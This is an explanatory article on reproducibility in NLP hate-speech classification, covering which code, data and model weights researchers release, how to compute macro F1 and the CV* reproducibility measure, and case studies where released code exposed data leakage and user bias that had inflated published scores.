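# Releasing code and model weights in NLP research on harmful content

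## What can be released, and what each part lets others check

A harmful-content classifier is a model that labels text as hateful, toxic, offensive or otherwise harmful, or scores it for one of these qualities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have worked on detecting hate speech since the early 2010s, mainly to help online platforms find abusive posts. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that older methods are limited, because keyword filters catch profanity but miss nuance, and human moderators cannot keep up with the volume.

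A paper on a new classifier usually reports the classifier's score on a benchmark, a public collection of labelled posts, and compares it with the scores of earlier systems. Others can check that score only as far as the authors' release allows. The authors may publish the source code (the programs that prepare the data, train the model and compute the scores), the trained model, both, or neither. Some use gated release, giving the files only to applicants who meet stated conditions.

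### How a classifier is made

Suppose a university group wants to detect hateful posts in English. It collects 10,000 posts from a social network, and three annotators follow written guidelines to label each one "hateful" or "not hateful". The majority vote determines the final label. The resulting data consists of the posts and their labels and, if the group kept them, the guidelines and each annotator's votes.

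The group then assigns 8,000 posts to training, 1,000 to validation (for choosing settings) and 1,000 to the final test. The list of which post went where is called the split, a small file that authors easily forget. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to repeat 22 highly cited AI studies and encountered an undescribed split four times. Of the problems they logged, this one and datasets that differed from the online version were the most closely associated with failure. A published split also lets outsiders check for data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training and inflates its score. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, list several ways this can happen: the same item can appear in both the training and test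 sets, researchers can use test data to choose the model's input features, or items from one person can appear in both sets.

For the model, the group starts from a pretrained language model such as Google's BERT, a neural network whose makers have already trained it on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on the 8,000 labelled posts. The program runs them through the network in small batches, compares each output with the annotators' label, and shifts the network's numerical weights a little to shrink the error. Some of this is random, for instance the order of the examples and the initial weights of the new output layer, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. Fine-tuning leaves three things to release:

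- the training code with its settings, including the seed;
- a record of the environment, meaning the versions of the software libraries and the hardware;
- the checkpoint, which is the saved weights of the trained model. Together with its settings and its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the network takes as input), a checkpoint runs without any retraining.

The finished classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each post. The group uses the validation posts to choose a decision threshold, say 0.5, and labels posts that score above it as hateful. The group then runs the classifier on the 1,000 test posts. This produces per-item predictions, a file with one number and one label per post, from which the evaluation code computes the single score in the paper.

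In *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) describe a complete research artefact as a container or virtual machine that runs anywhere and holds the source code, build scripts, a script for every experiment, the input data, the authors' own output data, and the scripts that turn that output into tables. Authors who release "the code" often release only some of these parts, and the released code often fails to run.

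### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of all posts that a classifier labels correctly, is a poor guide because harmful posts are usually a minority. If 100 of the 1,000 test posts are hateful and the invented classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly, it misses 40 hateful posts and flags 20 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 94%, but a program that never flags anything would reach 90%.

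Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower value. Here it is 0.667. The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives 0.967. Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, here 0.817, and counts every class equally, however few posts it has.

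| On the same 1,000 posts | Accuracy | Precision (hateful) | Recall (hateful) | F1 (hateful) | F1 (not hateful) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.967 | 0.817 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 0.915 | 0.556 | 0.750 | 0.638 | 0.952 | 0.795 |
| Program that flags nothing | 0.900 | none flagged | 0 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.474 |

The useless program trails by four points in accuracy and by 34 in macro F1. The middle row uses the same weights with a lower threshold, at which the classifier catches 75 hateful posts and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones. An outsider who had the checkpoint but wrongly guessed this lower threshold would get a macro F1 of 0.795 and might doubt the published 0.817.

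Two different formulas are called macro F1. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives the average of per-class F1 scores as the common definition, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) documents the use of another, the harmonic mean of class-averaged precision and class-averaged recall. On the invented predictions, the second formula gives 0.820 instead of 0.817, a harmless difference. In the worst case, the two differ by as much as 0.5, and they can rank the same classifiers differently. Evaluation code shows which formula a paper used. Per-item predictions also resolve the ambiguity, because anyone can compute either score from them.

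Per-item predictions also show the balance between missed hateful posts and wrong flags, which macro F1 does not. A classifier that caught 75 of the hateful posts with 50 wrong flags would have the same F1 of 0.667 on the hateful class as the one that caught 60 with 20 wrong flags. The difference matters to a platform that deletes flagged posts and to the people who wrote them.

### Four questions an outsider may ask

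"Can others check this result?" bundles together at least four questions, and each calls for different files.

| Question | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Does the same model give the same labels? | Checkpoint with tokenizer, settings and threshold; the test posts; the authors' per-item predictions |
| Does the same code give the same score? | Source code with settings and seed; data and split; the pretrained starting model; the environment |
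| Does the described method give a similar score? | A full written description; data and split; an exact definition of the metric |
| Does the finding hold on new data? | Newly labelled posts; the checkpoint, or the code to train again; the original labelling guidelines |

Rerunning a released model is the most direct check, and the easiest because it involves no training. Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, treat the ready-to-use system as what a test score measures, and use code, dependencies and training details only where no such system is available. The check works only if the authors record the exact model version behind the result and keep it available (version pinning). It reveals a misreported score or a wrong threshold, but it can't reveal leakage from the weights alone, because a model that had seen the test posts in training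 would return the same inflated score every time.

Source code lets others inspect how a model was trained, and a careful reader can find a data leak in it. Rerunning the code is less conclusive than it sounds. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, collected eight scores for one text classifier, a system that grades essays by language learners. The original paper reported a weighted F1 (an average in which larger classes count for more) of 0.726. Another researcher ran the same code with the same fixed seed and got 0.680 on a Mac, then 0.722 inside a Docker container, a packaged software environment. The environment alone produced a gap of four points, which many papers would present as progress. Two training runs can also match on average and still label many individual posts differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A successful rerun may also repeat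 a mistake, because, as Semmelrock and colleagues note, using the same code and data makes the same result more likely, including any errors.

New code written from the paper's description doesn't inherit the authors' bugs. If it reaches a similar score, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the original program. If it doesn't, the cause is hard to identify, since the authors may have erred, the paper may omit a detail, or the new code may have a bug. Studies that share code seem much easier to repeat. Gundersen and colleagues fully or partly repeated 86% of the studies that shared code and data, against 33% of those that shared data only. These percentages are based on 22 attempts at studies from the early and mid-2010s, with a limit of 40 hours each, and authors who share code may be more careful in other ways too. Their scheme sorts studies by whether a third party has the description,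 the code, the data, or all of them, but has no separate category for trained weights. This omission matters for a fine-tuned classifier, because someone with the code and data can train a similar model but may never get the same one.

The original test set can't show whether a finding holds on new data, which is the question closest to practical use. Researchers usually check this by training on one benchmark and testing on another. Yin and Zubiaga report that in one such comparison over four datasets, fine-tuned BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1. Part of such a drop may come from the labels rather than the model, since the datasets use different definitions of hate speech. Anyone with new posts can quickly test a released checkpoint on them and, if the code is also released, train the same method on them.

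The benchmarks differ in the kind of content they label. Hate-speech datasets mark attacks on people for their ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits. The widely used dataset by Waseem and Hovy labels racism and sexism, while the one by Davidson and colleagues separates hate speech from language that is merely offensive. Offensive-language datasets also cover rudeness and profanity. The best known is OLID, the basis of the shared task OffensEval. In a shared task, teams build systems for the same data and organisers rank them on a common test set. Toxicity benchmarks use online comments, such as the Wikipedia comments that the company Jigsaw released through the competition site Kaggle, with labels including threat, insult and identity hate. Narrower datasets cover misogyny, personal attacks, harassment, or open and covert aggression. Experts labelled some of these datasets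 and crowd workers labelled others.

### Reproducibility as a measurement

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Belz and colleagues cite one group of authors for whom "reproducing" a result means running the same code on the same data and "replicating" it means writing new code, and another author who uses the two words nearly the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its own definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so that a result now counts as "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the authors' own artefacts and "replicated" when the group develops its artefacts independently. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, find such definitions too strict and accept any independent investigation that reaches the same conclusions from the authors'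 documentation. They also cite a survey in which 45% of papers used "reproducibility", "repeatability" and "replicability" interchangeably. Two plainer terms avoid most of this confusion: a reproduction is an attempt to obtain a published result again with the authors' own code, data or weights, and a reimplementation is an attempt to obtain it with new code written from the paper's description.

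Researchers can disagree about whether a reproduction has succeeded. Four teams repeated the essay-grading study and reported similarly large differences from the original, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed. Belz and colleagues therefore drop the yes-or-no verdict and borrow a definition from metrology, the science of measurement. It defines reproducibility as the precision of measurements made under conditions that may differ, where precision means how closely the measurements agree, not the metric used to evaluate classifiers. These conditions can be anything that may change between measurements, such as the code, the training environment, the implementation of the metric, the test set and the people running the experiment. Anyone who reports a figure should state which conditions changed. If none did, the term is repeatability.

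Their measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, with corrections for the tiny samples usual in NLP. The version that Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out is:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* ÷ m

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean, and s* is the sample standard deviation divided by a correction factor that depends on n (0.886 for three scores). Suppose the invented group reports a macro F1 of 0.82, and two other teams retrain from its code and get 0.80 and 0.78. The mean is 0.80. The deviations from the mean are 0.02, 0 and −0.02, and their squares add up to 0.0008. Dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives 0.0004, and the square root of that is the sample standard deviation, 0.02. Dividing this by 0.886 gives s* = 0.0226, which is 2.82% of the mean. Multiplying that percentage by 1 + 1/12 gives a CV* of about 3.06.

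The eight essay-grading scores come to 3.8 by the same measure, which Belz thought high for an automatic metric. Belz later suggested that values below about 1 are good, but only when each team scores identical system outputs under identical conditions. There is no agreed limit for retrained models, and three scores are a small sample.

A low CV* also doesn't show that two runs agree on individual posts or on which classifier did better. For labels, Belz uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance and requires the per-item predictions of both runs. For findings, Belz uses the share of system pairs that two experiments rank in the same order. If a paper compares three classifiers and a reproduction reverses one of the three pairs, the share is two thirds, however close the scores are.

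## What released code revealed about two leading hate-speech classifiers

Two teams in India published classifiers that seemed to nearly solve hate-speech detection on Twitter. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reported an F1 of 0.93, about 18 points above the best earlier method. *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (Agrawal and Awekar, 2018) reported 0.94. Both teams put source code online, and researchers who read and reran it found that data leakage had inflated the two scores by 15 to 20 points of macro F1.

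Both teams used the dataset by Waseem and Hovy, about 16,000 tweets labelled racist (12%), sexist (20%) or neither. Waseem and Hovy had found the tweets by searching for slurs and terms that often appear in hateful posts. They released only the labels and the tweets' identifiers, so every later team had to download the texts and got a slightly smaller set.

### The two classifiers

Both classifiers represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. They process the tweet with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that takes in words one at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier ones.

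Badjatiya and colleagues first trained an LSTM on the labelled tweets, starting from random embeddings. They then kept only the trained embeddings, averaged those of the words in each tweet, and passed the average to gradient-boosted decision trees, a classifier made of many small trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. The LSTM alone scored 0.804, slightly below the 0.816 of a simple baseline built on word frequencies. Adding the trees raised the score to 0.930. The same method starting from GloVe embeddings pretrained on two billion tweets scored only 0.848, and the authors were surprised that random embeddings did better.

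The 0.930 is a weighted F1 from ten-fold cross-validation. In this procedure, researchers divide the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until every part has been the test set once, and report the average of the ten scores. Each round has to start with an untrained model, because a model from an earlier round was already trained on the current test tweets.

Agrawal and Awekar tested several neural networks, including LSTMs that process text in both directions, on the same tweets, on Wikipedia comments and on posts from the question-and-answer site Formspring. Bullying posts were a minority in all three datasets, so they oversampled these posts by including each one three times. For one version of the network, this raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.96 on racist tweets and from 0.65 to 0.93 on sexist tweets. The headline 0.94 came from a variant that started with embeddings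 trained on another of the three datasets.

### A repository without the best classifier

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Nunes (2019), in *Stop PropagHate at SemEval-2019 Tasks 5 and 6*, set out to reproduce the 0.93 score and then enter the same classifier in two competitions. They chose the paper that reported this score partly because its authors had published their code. The version they downloaded in December 2018 did not state which version of Python it needed, or which versions of some libraries. It also lacked the classifiers that combine a neural network with boosted trees, including the one that had scored 0.93. The paper was two pages long and referred readers to the code for set-up details, so the best system was not fully described anywhere.

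The available code had a bug in its cross-validation. The program created the LSTM once and trained it through all ten rounds without resetting it, so only the first round tested the network on unseen tweets. The second round's test tweets had been among the first round's training tweets, and by the tenth round the network had trained on the test tweets in nine earlier rounds. When Fortuna and colleagues ran the program, macro F1 was 0.76 in the first round and 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.89 in the next nine. They give the average as 0.89, though these ten values average 0.85.

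Fortuna and colleagues then built their own version, which kept the LSTM but gave the boosted trees the 50 numbers from the network's last hidden layer instead of the original's averaged embeddings. They also merged "racist" and "sexist" into one hateful class and set aside a tenth of the tweets for a final test. The best variant reached a macro F1 of 0.72 in cross-validation and 0.78 on the final test. They concluded that they could not replicate the study, and pointed out that another group had failed the year before.

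Badjatiya and colleagues replied that the public repository was not the final version of the project, but they had not updated it by the time Fortuna and colleagues submitted their paper. The instructions in a copy stored in 2024, *twitter hatespeech*, do list a boosted-tree program. Under these instructions, the user first trains a network, which saves a model file, and then runs the trees on that file. It is unclear when Badjatiya and colleagues added this step.

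### Matching the scores, then removing the leak

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) first repeated both studies with their original flaws, then corrected the flaws. The first step gave results close to the published ones, with a macro F1 of 0.931 for the method of Badjatiya and colleagues and 0.945 for that of Agrawal and Awekar. For the latter, they used a plain bidirectional LSTM instead of the variant behind the headline figure, so they nearly matched that figure without repeating the experiment that produced it.

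The method of Badjatiya and colleagues leaked test labels through its word embeddings. The LSTM was trained on all the labelled tweets, and cross-validation began only with the trees. Suppose a word occurs in only one tweet, which is labelled "racist" and later used for testing. Only that label moves the word's embedding during LSTM training, pulling it towards those of other words from racist tweets. The trees then classify the tweet using the average of its word embeddings, which already contains information about its label.

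Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, had already noticed that the LSTM was also trained on the test tweets. They mention this in passing to explain why random embeddings did so well for Badjatiya and colleagues, when GloVe did better in Mishra and colleagues' own tests. They argue that the random embeddings had overfitted, meaning that they had adapted to these particular tweets. Mishra and colleagues' modified version of the method reached a weighted F1 of 0.824, while a much simpler classifier that counts short sequences of characters reached 0.838 in the same experiment.

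Arango and colleagues removed the leak by training the embeddings only on the training part of each round. Macro F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731. The drop was largest for the sexist class, where F1 fell from 0.893 to 0.609 and the classifier now missed more than half of the sexist tweets.

The weighted average, which Badjatiya and colleagues had used as their measure, fell from 0.946 to 0.807. (Arango and colleagues label this row a micro average, but in a true micro average over tweets with one label each, precision and recall would be equal, and here they differ.) The corrected 0.807 is no better than the 0.816 that Badjatiya and colleagues had reported for their word-frequency baseline. The two experiments used slightly different sets of surviving tweets, so a one-point gap means little, but the two-step method's large advantage had disappeared.

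Fortuna and colleagues may have found the same flaw as Arango and colleagues. A network that goes through ten rounds without a reset has trained on every tweet by the end. If the program saved that network and the trees then used its embeddings, this would produce exactly the problem that Arango and colleagues describe.

### Why one team matched the result and the other did not

Fortuna and colleagues suggested that their score was lower because they had used two classes where the original had three, and because the original code had the cross-validation bug. The difference in classes is unlikely to explain much, since merging the racist and sexist classes removes the error of confusing them with each other and should, if anything, make the task easier. Their system also passed different features to the trees, and they reported macro F1 where the original reported a weighted score. These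 differences probably lowered their score by a few points. In the faithful rerun by Arango and colleagues, the macro and weighted scores were only 1.5 points apart.

The leak explains most of the remaining difference in scores. Arango and colleagues matched the published 0.93 because they kept the leak. Fortuna and colleagues had no code for the best classifier and worked around the bug they had found in the network, so their scores were close to what the method achieves on unseen tweets. These scores were nearer the classifier's real performance than the published one, even though the attempt looked like a failed reproduction. Their 0.72 and 0.78 lie on either side of the corrected 0.731, and the one clean round of the original program had given 0.76.

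### How tripled tweets reached the test set

Agrawal and Awekar write that they replicated bullying posts "thrice in the training data", but their code tripled the hateful tweets in the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Copies of the same tweet could therefore appear in both sets. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and tripled only the hateful tweets in the training set, macro F1 dropped from 0.945 to 0.796. F1 on racist tweets fell from 0.954 to 0.750, close to what Agrawal and Awekar had reported without oversampling.

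Arango and colleagues show how serious this is with an example in which 15% of the data is held out for testing after the tripling. If there are 1,000 hateful tweets, they become 3,000 copies, each with a 15% chance of landing in the test set.

| Copies in the test set | Probability | Tweets | Test copies | Test copies with a twin in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85³ = 0.614 | 614 | 0 | 0 |
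| One | 3 × 0.15 × 0.85² = 0.325 | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| Two | 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 = 0.057 | 57 | 115 | 115 |
| All three | 0.15³ = 0.003 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total (rounded) | 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 440 |

In the appendix of their paper, they add the probabilities in the two middle rows and get 0.38, which is the correct share of all hateful tweets with copies in both the training and test sets. In the main text, however, they use this figure as the recall of a trivial classifier that flags a test tweet as hateful if the same tweet is in the training set. They give this classifier an F1 of 0.55 on hateful tweets and 0.76 on the others, for an average of 0.66.

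Recall is measured only on the test set, so the 614 tweets with no copy there cannot count as misses. Of the 450 hateful copies in the test set, about 440 (97.75%) have a twin in training. A test copy has no twin in training only if both other copies also landed in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.15², or 2.25%.

The rest follows from the paper's own assumptions, that half of the test set is hateful and that no other tweets repeat:

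- On hateful tweets, precision is 1 and recall 0.9775, so F1 is 2 × 0.9775 ÷ 1.9775 = 0.989.
- On the others, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0225) = 0.978, so F1 is also 0.989.

A program that only memorises would have a macro F1 of about 0.989, not 0.66. The higher figure makes the criticism by Arango and colleagues much stronger, because under this split a lookup table with no model of language would beat the trained network's 0.945. With ten-fold cross-validation, where a tenth of the data is held out each time, the chance of a twin in training rises to 99%. The network's corrected score of 0.796 suggests that it had learned something beyond memorised examples, but the original 0.945 was not evidence of that.

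Another team, Dadvar and Eckert (2018), had reported reproducing and validating Agrawal and Awekar's findings in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*. Their F1 on racist tweets rose from about 0.76 to 0.97 with oversampling. On a new set of 54,000 YouTube comments, tripling the bullying comments raised F1 from 0.12 to 0.92 in one configuration. Repeating comments adds no new examples to learn from, so a gain of 80 points is hard to explain unless copies had reached the test set here as well. Dadvar and Eckert refer readers to the original repository for the code but never mention leakage.

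### Two users behind most of the hateful tweets

The corrected scores still depend on a weakness in the data. Arango and colleagues looked up who had written the 14,949 tweets they could still download. Eight users had written all the racist tweets, and one of the eight had written 96% of them. Another user had written 44% of the sexist tweets. Together, these two users had written more than 3,000 tweets, 65% of those labelled hateful. Mishra and colleagues, who had recovered somewhat more of the dataset, found that only five of its 1,875 authors had written racist tweets.

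Arango and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that can only recognise the two users. It labels all of one user's tweets racist, all of the other's sexist, and everyone else's harmless. They give its F1 as 0.87 for both the micro and macro averages. Based on their percentages, 0.87 is correct for the weighted average, but macro F1 is about 0.84. Even 0.84 is higher than the corrected scores of both classifiers. Neither classifier receives the author's name, but someone who posts hundreds of tweets on one theme keeps using the same words and hashtags, and a classifier can learn those instead of what makes a tweet hateful.

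They tested this by splitting the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. They also trained both classifiers on all the Waseem and Hovy tweets and tested them on tweets from HatEval, a 2019 competition on hate speech against immigrants and women. In both tests, they treated "racist" and "sexist" as a single hateful class.

| Macro F1 measured by Arango and colleagues | Method of Badjatiya and colleagues | Method of Agrawal and Awekar |
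|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Leak removed | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Tested on HatEval | 0.475 | 0.472 |
| No user in both training and test | 0.439 | 0.349 |

When no users appeared in both the training and test sets, Agrawal and Awekar's method found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Its macro F1 was 0.349. Based on the counts in the paper's appendix, a program that flags nothing would have averaged about 0.32 on the same test sets, so the method was close to useless.

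The test was harsh, though, because it also changed the balance of the classes. So few people wrote the hateful tweets that moving a single prolific user shifts that balance. In two of the three divisions, hateful tweets made up about 27% of the training set but 59% and 66% of the test set. A classifier trained on data with few hateful tweets will do badly on those test sets even if it has not learned to recognise individual users. Results on this dataset depend heavily on which users are in the test set, but the figures don't separate the effect of recognising users from that of the changed balance.

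The drop on HatEval may also have more than one cause, because its organisers defined and collected hate speech in their own way. Arango and colleagues tried to isolate the role of users by building a training set spread more evenly across them. They allowed at most 250 tweets per user and class, and added hateful tweets from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues. F1 on the hateful class of HatEval then rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one method and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other, with half as many training tweets.

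They read this as support for their view of user bias, but much of the gain came from flagging more tweets. The retrained version of the first method wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless tweets, and only 45% of its flags were correct, compared with 42% for flagging tweets at random. Also, because all the added tweets were hateful, a classifier could partly succeed in cross-validation on the new set by telling the two collections apart.

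### What the code exposed, and what a checkpoint would have added

The source code for each classifier shows the error that inflated its score. One classifier's code performed two operations in the wrong order, and the other's used the wrong tweets to train the embeddings. Rerunning a checkpoint of either classifier on the original test tweets would only have reproduced the inflated score.

The code mattered even more because the papers did not reveal the problem. Badjatiya and colleagues do not say which tweets they used to train the embeddings. Agrawal and Awekar describe the correct procedure, so a team working only from their text would probably have tripled the tweets after the split and scored about 0.80, without learning why this differed from the published score.

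Publishing the code made the discovery possible, but someone still had to read it closely. Dadvar and Eckert knew of the repository and still confirmed the inflated result. Others found the user bias through tweet identifiers that Waseem and Hovy had released, rather than through code or weights. The identifiers let them look up who wrote each tweet. HatEval's organisers declined to share user information, so the same check cannot be run on their data.

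A checkpoint would still have helped. Fortuna and colleagues could not obtain the classifier that had scored 0.93 and had to guess how it worked. With the saved embeddings and trees, they could have checked the score and then run the same classifier on the competition data. Arango and colleagues had to retrain both classifiers before testing them on HatEval, so the scores of 0.475 and 0.472 are for their retrained versions, not the original models.

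Poor results on new tweets might also have prompted someone to look for a fault sooner, although such results are easy to attribute to other causes. Agrawal and Awekar had applied their Twitter-trained network to Wikipedia comments without further training and got an F1 of 0.10. They concluded that bullying differs between platforms, which may well partly explain the low score.

A full check would have required ten checkpoints per paper rather than one, because a cross-validated score is the average of ten classifiers' scores. It would also have required a list of the tweets held out from each classifier. For the method of Badjatiya and colleagues, the checkpoints could have given readers a hint of the leak, because all ten would have contained the same embeddings, which would have differed if the networks had been trained separately.

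## Reproductions without the original code or the original posts

Arango and colleagues could find the leaks in two hate-speech classifiers because both came with source code and most of the tweets were still online. Another team got code that did not run as published, and a third got no code at all. Anyone who downloads an old Twitter dataset also gets fewer tweets than its creators labelled.

### A sentiment classifier that lost its lead

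At ACL 2021, a leading NLP conference, Zhou and colleagues presented a classifier based on the idea that hateful posts tend to be negative in tone. They trained it on hate speech and sentiment at the same time, so that 31,962 tweets with sentiment labels could help it recognise hate. It also receives a signal when a post contains a word from a dictionary of derogatory terms. The full classifier did better than a version without the sentiment task and a version with neither addition.

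Brivio and Çöltekin (2022), in *[¬Re] Hate Speech Detection based on Sentiment Knowledge Sharing*, reran all three versions for the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers test published claims. The public code crashed when Brivio and Çöltekin followed its instructions, because of formatting problems, missing code and values written directly into the program. One layer of the network had 200 units in the paper but 150 in the code. They found no explanation of how to switch off the dictionary. They also had to guess some settings, because Zhou and colleagues answered only some of their questions on GitHub and none by email.

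They trained each version ten times from different starting weights, on HatEval and on the dataset by Davidson and colleagues.

| Version | HatEval macro F1, original | HatEval macro F1, reproduced | Davidson weighted F1, original | Davidson weighted F1, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier | 65.2 | 60.88 ± 1.64 | 96.3 | 93.62 ± 2.37 |
| No sentiment task | 61.3 | 63.05 ± 0.63 | 94.3 | 94.11 ± 1.58 |
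| No sentiment task, no dictionary | 59.3 | 60.47 ± 1.40 | 94.0 | 94.12 ± 1.73 |

On HatEval, the full classifier went from leading the version without sentiment by 3.9 points to trailing it by 2.2. With ten runs of each, that deficit is about four times its standard error, so random variation in the starting weights is unlikely to explain it.

The result on Davidson's dataset is weaker evidence. Brivio and Çöltekin place the original score of 96.3 well outside the range of their own runs, but it is only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, using the standard deviation in their table. That standard deviation may also include variation between cross-validation rounds. The score is also uninformative here because 94% of these tweets are not hateful. A program that flags nothing would get a weighted F1 of 91.4 and an accuracy of 94.2%, which is higher than the accuracy of all three reproduced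 versions.

The label [¬Re] in the title marks a failed replication, but Brivio and Çöltekin allow that Zhou and colleagues may have used settings they did not report, or that the repairs to the code may have changed the method. A checkpoint of the full classifier would have helped narrow down the cause. If it scored 65.2 on the HatEval test set, the published training recipe would be incomplete, and if it didn't, the published score would be wrong. Even a matching score could have come from the luckiest of many training runs, and a single checkpoint can't show whether it did.

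### A missing list of swear words

Classifiers often label harmless tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this is due to swear words. They fine-tuned one BERT model on Davidson's dataset and another on a dataset by Founta and colleagues. They then took about 6,000 tweets that were probably in African American English, replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning, and classified both versions.

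With the first model, the share labelled offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share labelled hate speech from 2.5% to 1.9%. With the second, "abusive" fell from 67.8% to 51.0% and "hate" from 27.9% to 5.5%. So the effect already varied greatly between models and labels, with relative reductions ranging from about a quarter to about four fifths.

Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, tested this claim without any source code. They could easily get the three datasets and a pretrained BERT, and they trained their own classifiers, although the original paper left out some training details. They could not recreate the dictionary that paired each swear word with its replacement. They confirmed that tweets without swear words were less often labelled hateful, offensive or abusive, but found the classification "very sensitive" to the choice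 of dictionary.

Harris and colleagues started with the swear words in LIWC, a commercial word list, and added many more from the tweets because LIWC lacked words common in African American English. They chose replacements by cosine similarity, a measure that is high for words that appear in similar contexts. In the project description, *Reproducing the result of the paper "Exploring the ..."*, Bose and Pandey mention only the LIWC list and the most similar word for each entry. The word most similar to a swear word is often another swear word, so a procedure like this depends on how the candidates are filtered. In one example from Harris and colleagues, "h\*\*\*" replaces "hell", which few readers would guess from the project description.

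Their replacements were imperfect too. In a hand check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The dictionary would have fitted in a short text file, but it mattered more here than the trained weights, because with the two checkpoints alone, Bose and colleagues would still have had to guess which words to replace.

### Lower scores and two doubtful verdicts

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, had the authors' code, their data and a co-author who answered emails. They tested a method by Kennedy and colleagues for classifiers that overreact to names of groups, such as "Muslim" or "gay". The method estimates how much a group name contributes to the hate score by masking the name and averaging the change in the score over many sampled versions of the surrounding words. Training then minimises

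L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

Here L′ is the ordinary classification error, φ(w) is the estimated contribution of the group name w, the sum runs over all group names in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The network can reduce the penalty only by relying less on the names. A simpler alternative is to delete the names before training.

Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from two far-right sites, Gab and Stormfront. They also tested the classifiers on New York Times articles that mention the groups and presumably contain no hate speech, so accuracy on these articles measures how rarely a classifier gives a false positive.

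| Measure | Method | Original | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, F1 | Plain BERT | 67.9 | 60.1 |
| | Names deleted | 63.4 | 57.8 |
| | Penalty | 69.5 | 64.2 |
| Gab, recall | Names deleted | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| | Penalty | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Trained on Stormfront, accuracy on news articles | Plain BERT | 92.3 | 91.9 |
| | Names deleted | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| | Penalty | 95.4 | 90.9 |

Purohit and colleagues write that they could not confirm that the penalty's main advantage over deleting the names on Gab is higher recall. Their own figures support this claim, since the recall advantage was 9.0 points in the original and 10.2 in the reproduction. They seem to have rejected it because all their Gab scores for the method were lower than in the original. They report confirming the improvements on Stormfront, but there the penalty lowered accuracy on news articles by one point compared with plain BERT,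 after raising it by three in the original. The one-point drop is well within the variation between runs.

They suggest that their older graphics card caused the lower Gab scores. A slower card lengthens training, but it is unlikely to lower F1 by five to eight points with every method, including plain BERT. A difference in data preparation or the pretrained model seems more plausible. Running the original checkpoints on the Gab test posts would have shown whether the gap came from training or evaluation.

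They could still use the code to train the method on tweets that Kennedy and colleagues had not used. The penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4 on those tweets.

Mixed outcomes like this are common even when authors share both code and data. Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight NLP papers that shared both, and Gundersen and colleagues report their success rate as 25%.

### Tweets that disappear

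Waseem and Hovy's dataset was released only as tweet identifiers, so it shrinks whenever a post or an account disappears. For *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, Klubička and Fernández (2018) downloaded the dataset in May 2017, about a year after its release, and retrieved 16,172 of the 16,907 tweets, a loss of 4.3%. In late 2018, Arango and colleagues could still retrieve 14,949, bringing the loss to 11.6%.

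Klubička and Fernández also tried to repeat Waseem and Hovy's own experiment, which used a simple classifier based on short sequences of characters. They got an F1 of 0.71 instead of 0.74. The 735 deleted tweets probably explain little of the difference. The new classifier had an accuracy of 0.84, and labelling all of those tweets correctly would have raised it only to 0.847.

Missing details are a more likely cause. Waseem and Hovy did not state which implementation of the algorithm they used, whether they rescaled the inputs, or whether they recorded each character sequence's presence, frequency or weighted frequency. Their best version also used the gender of the users who wrote the tweets, which they worked out for about half of the users and did not release.

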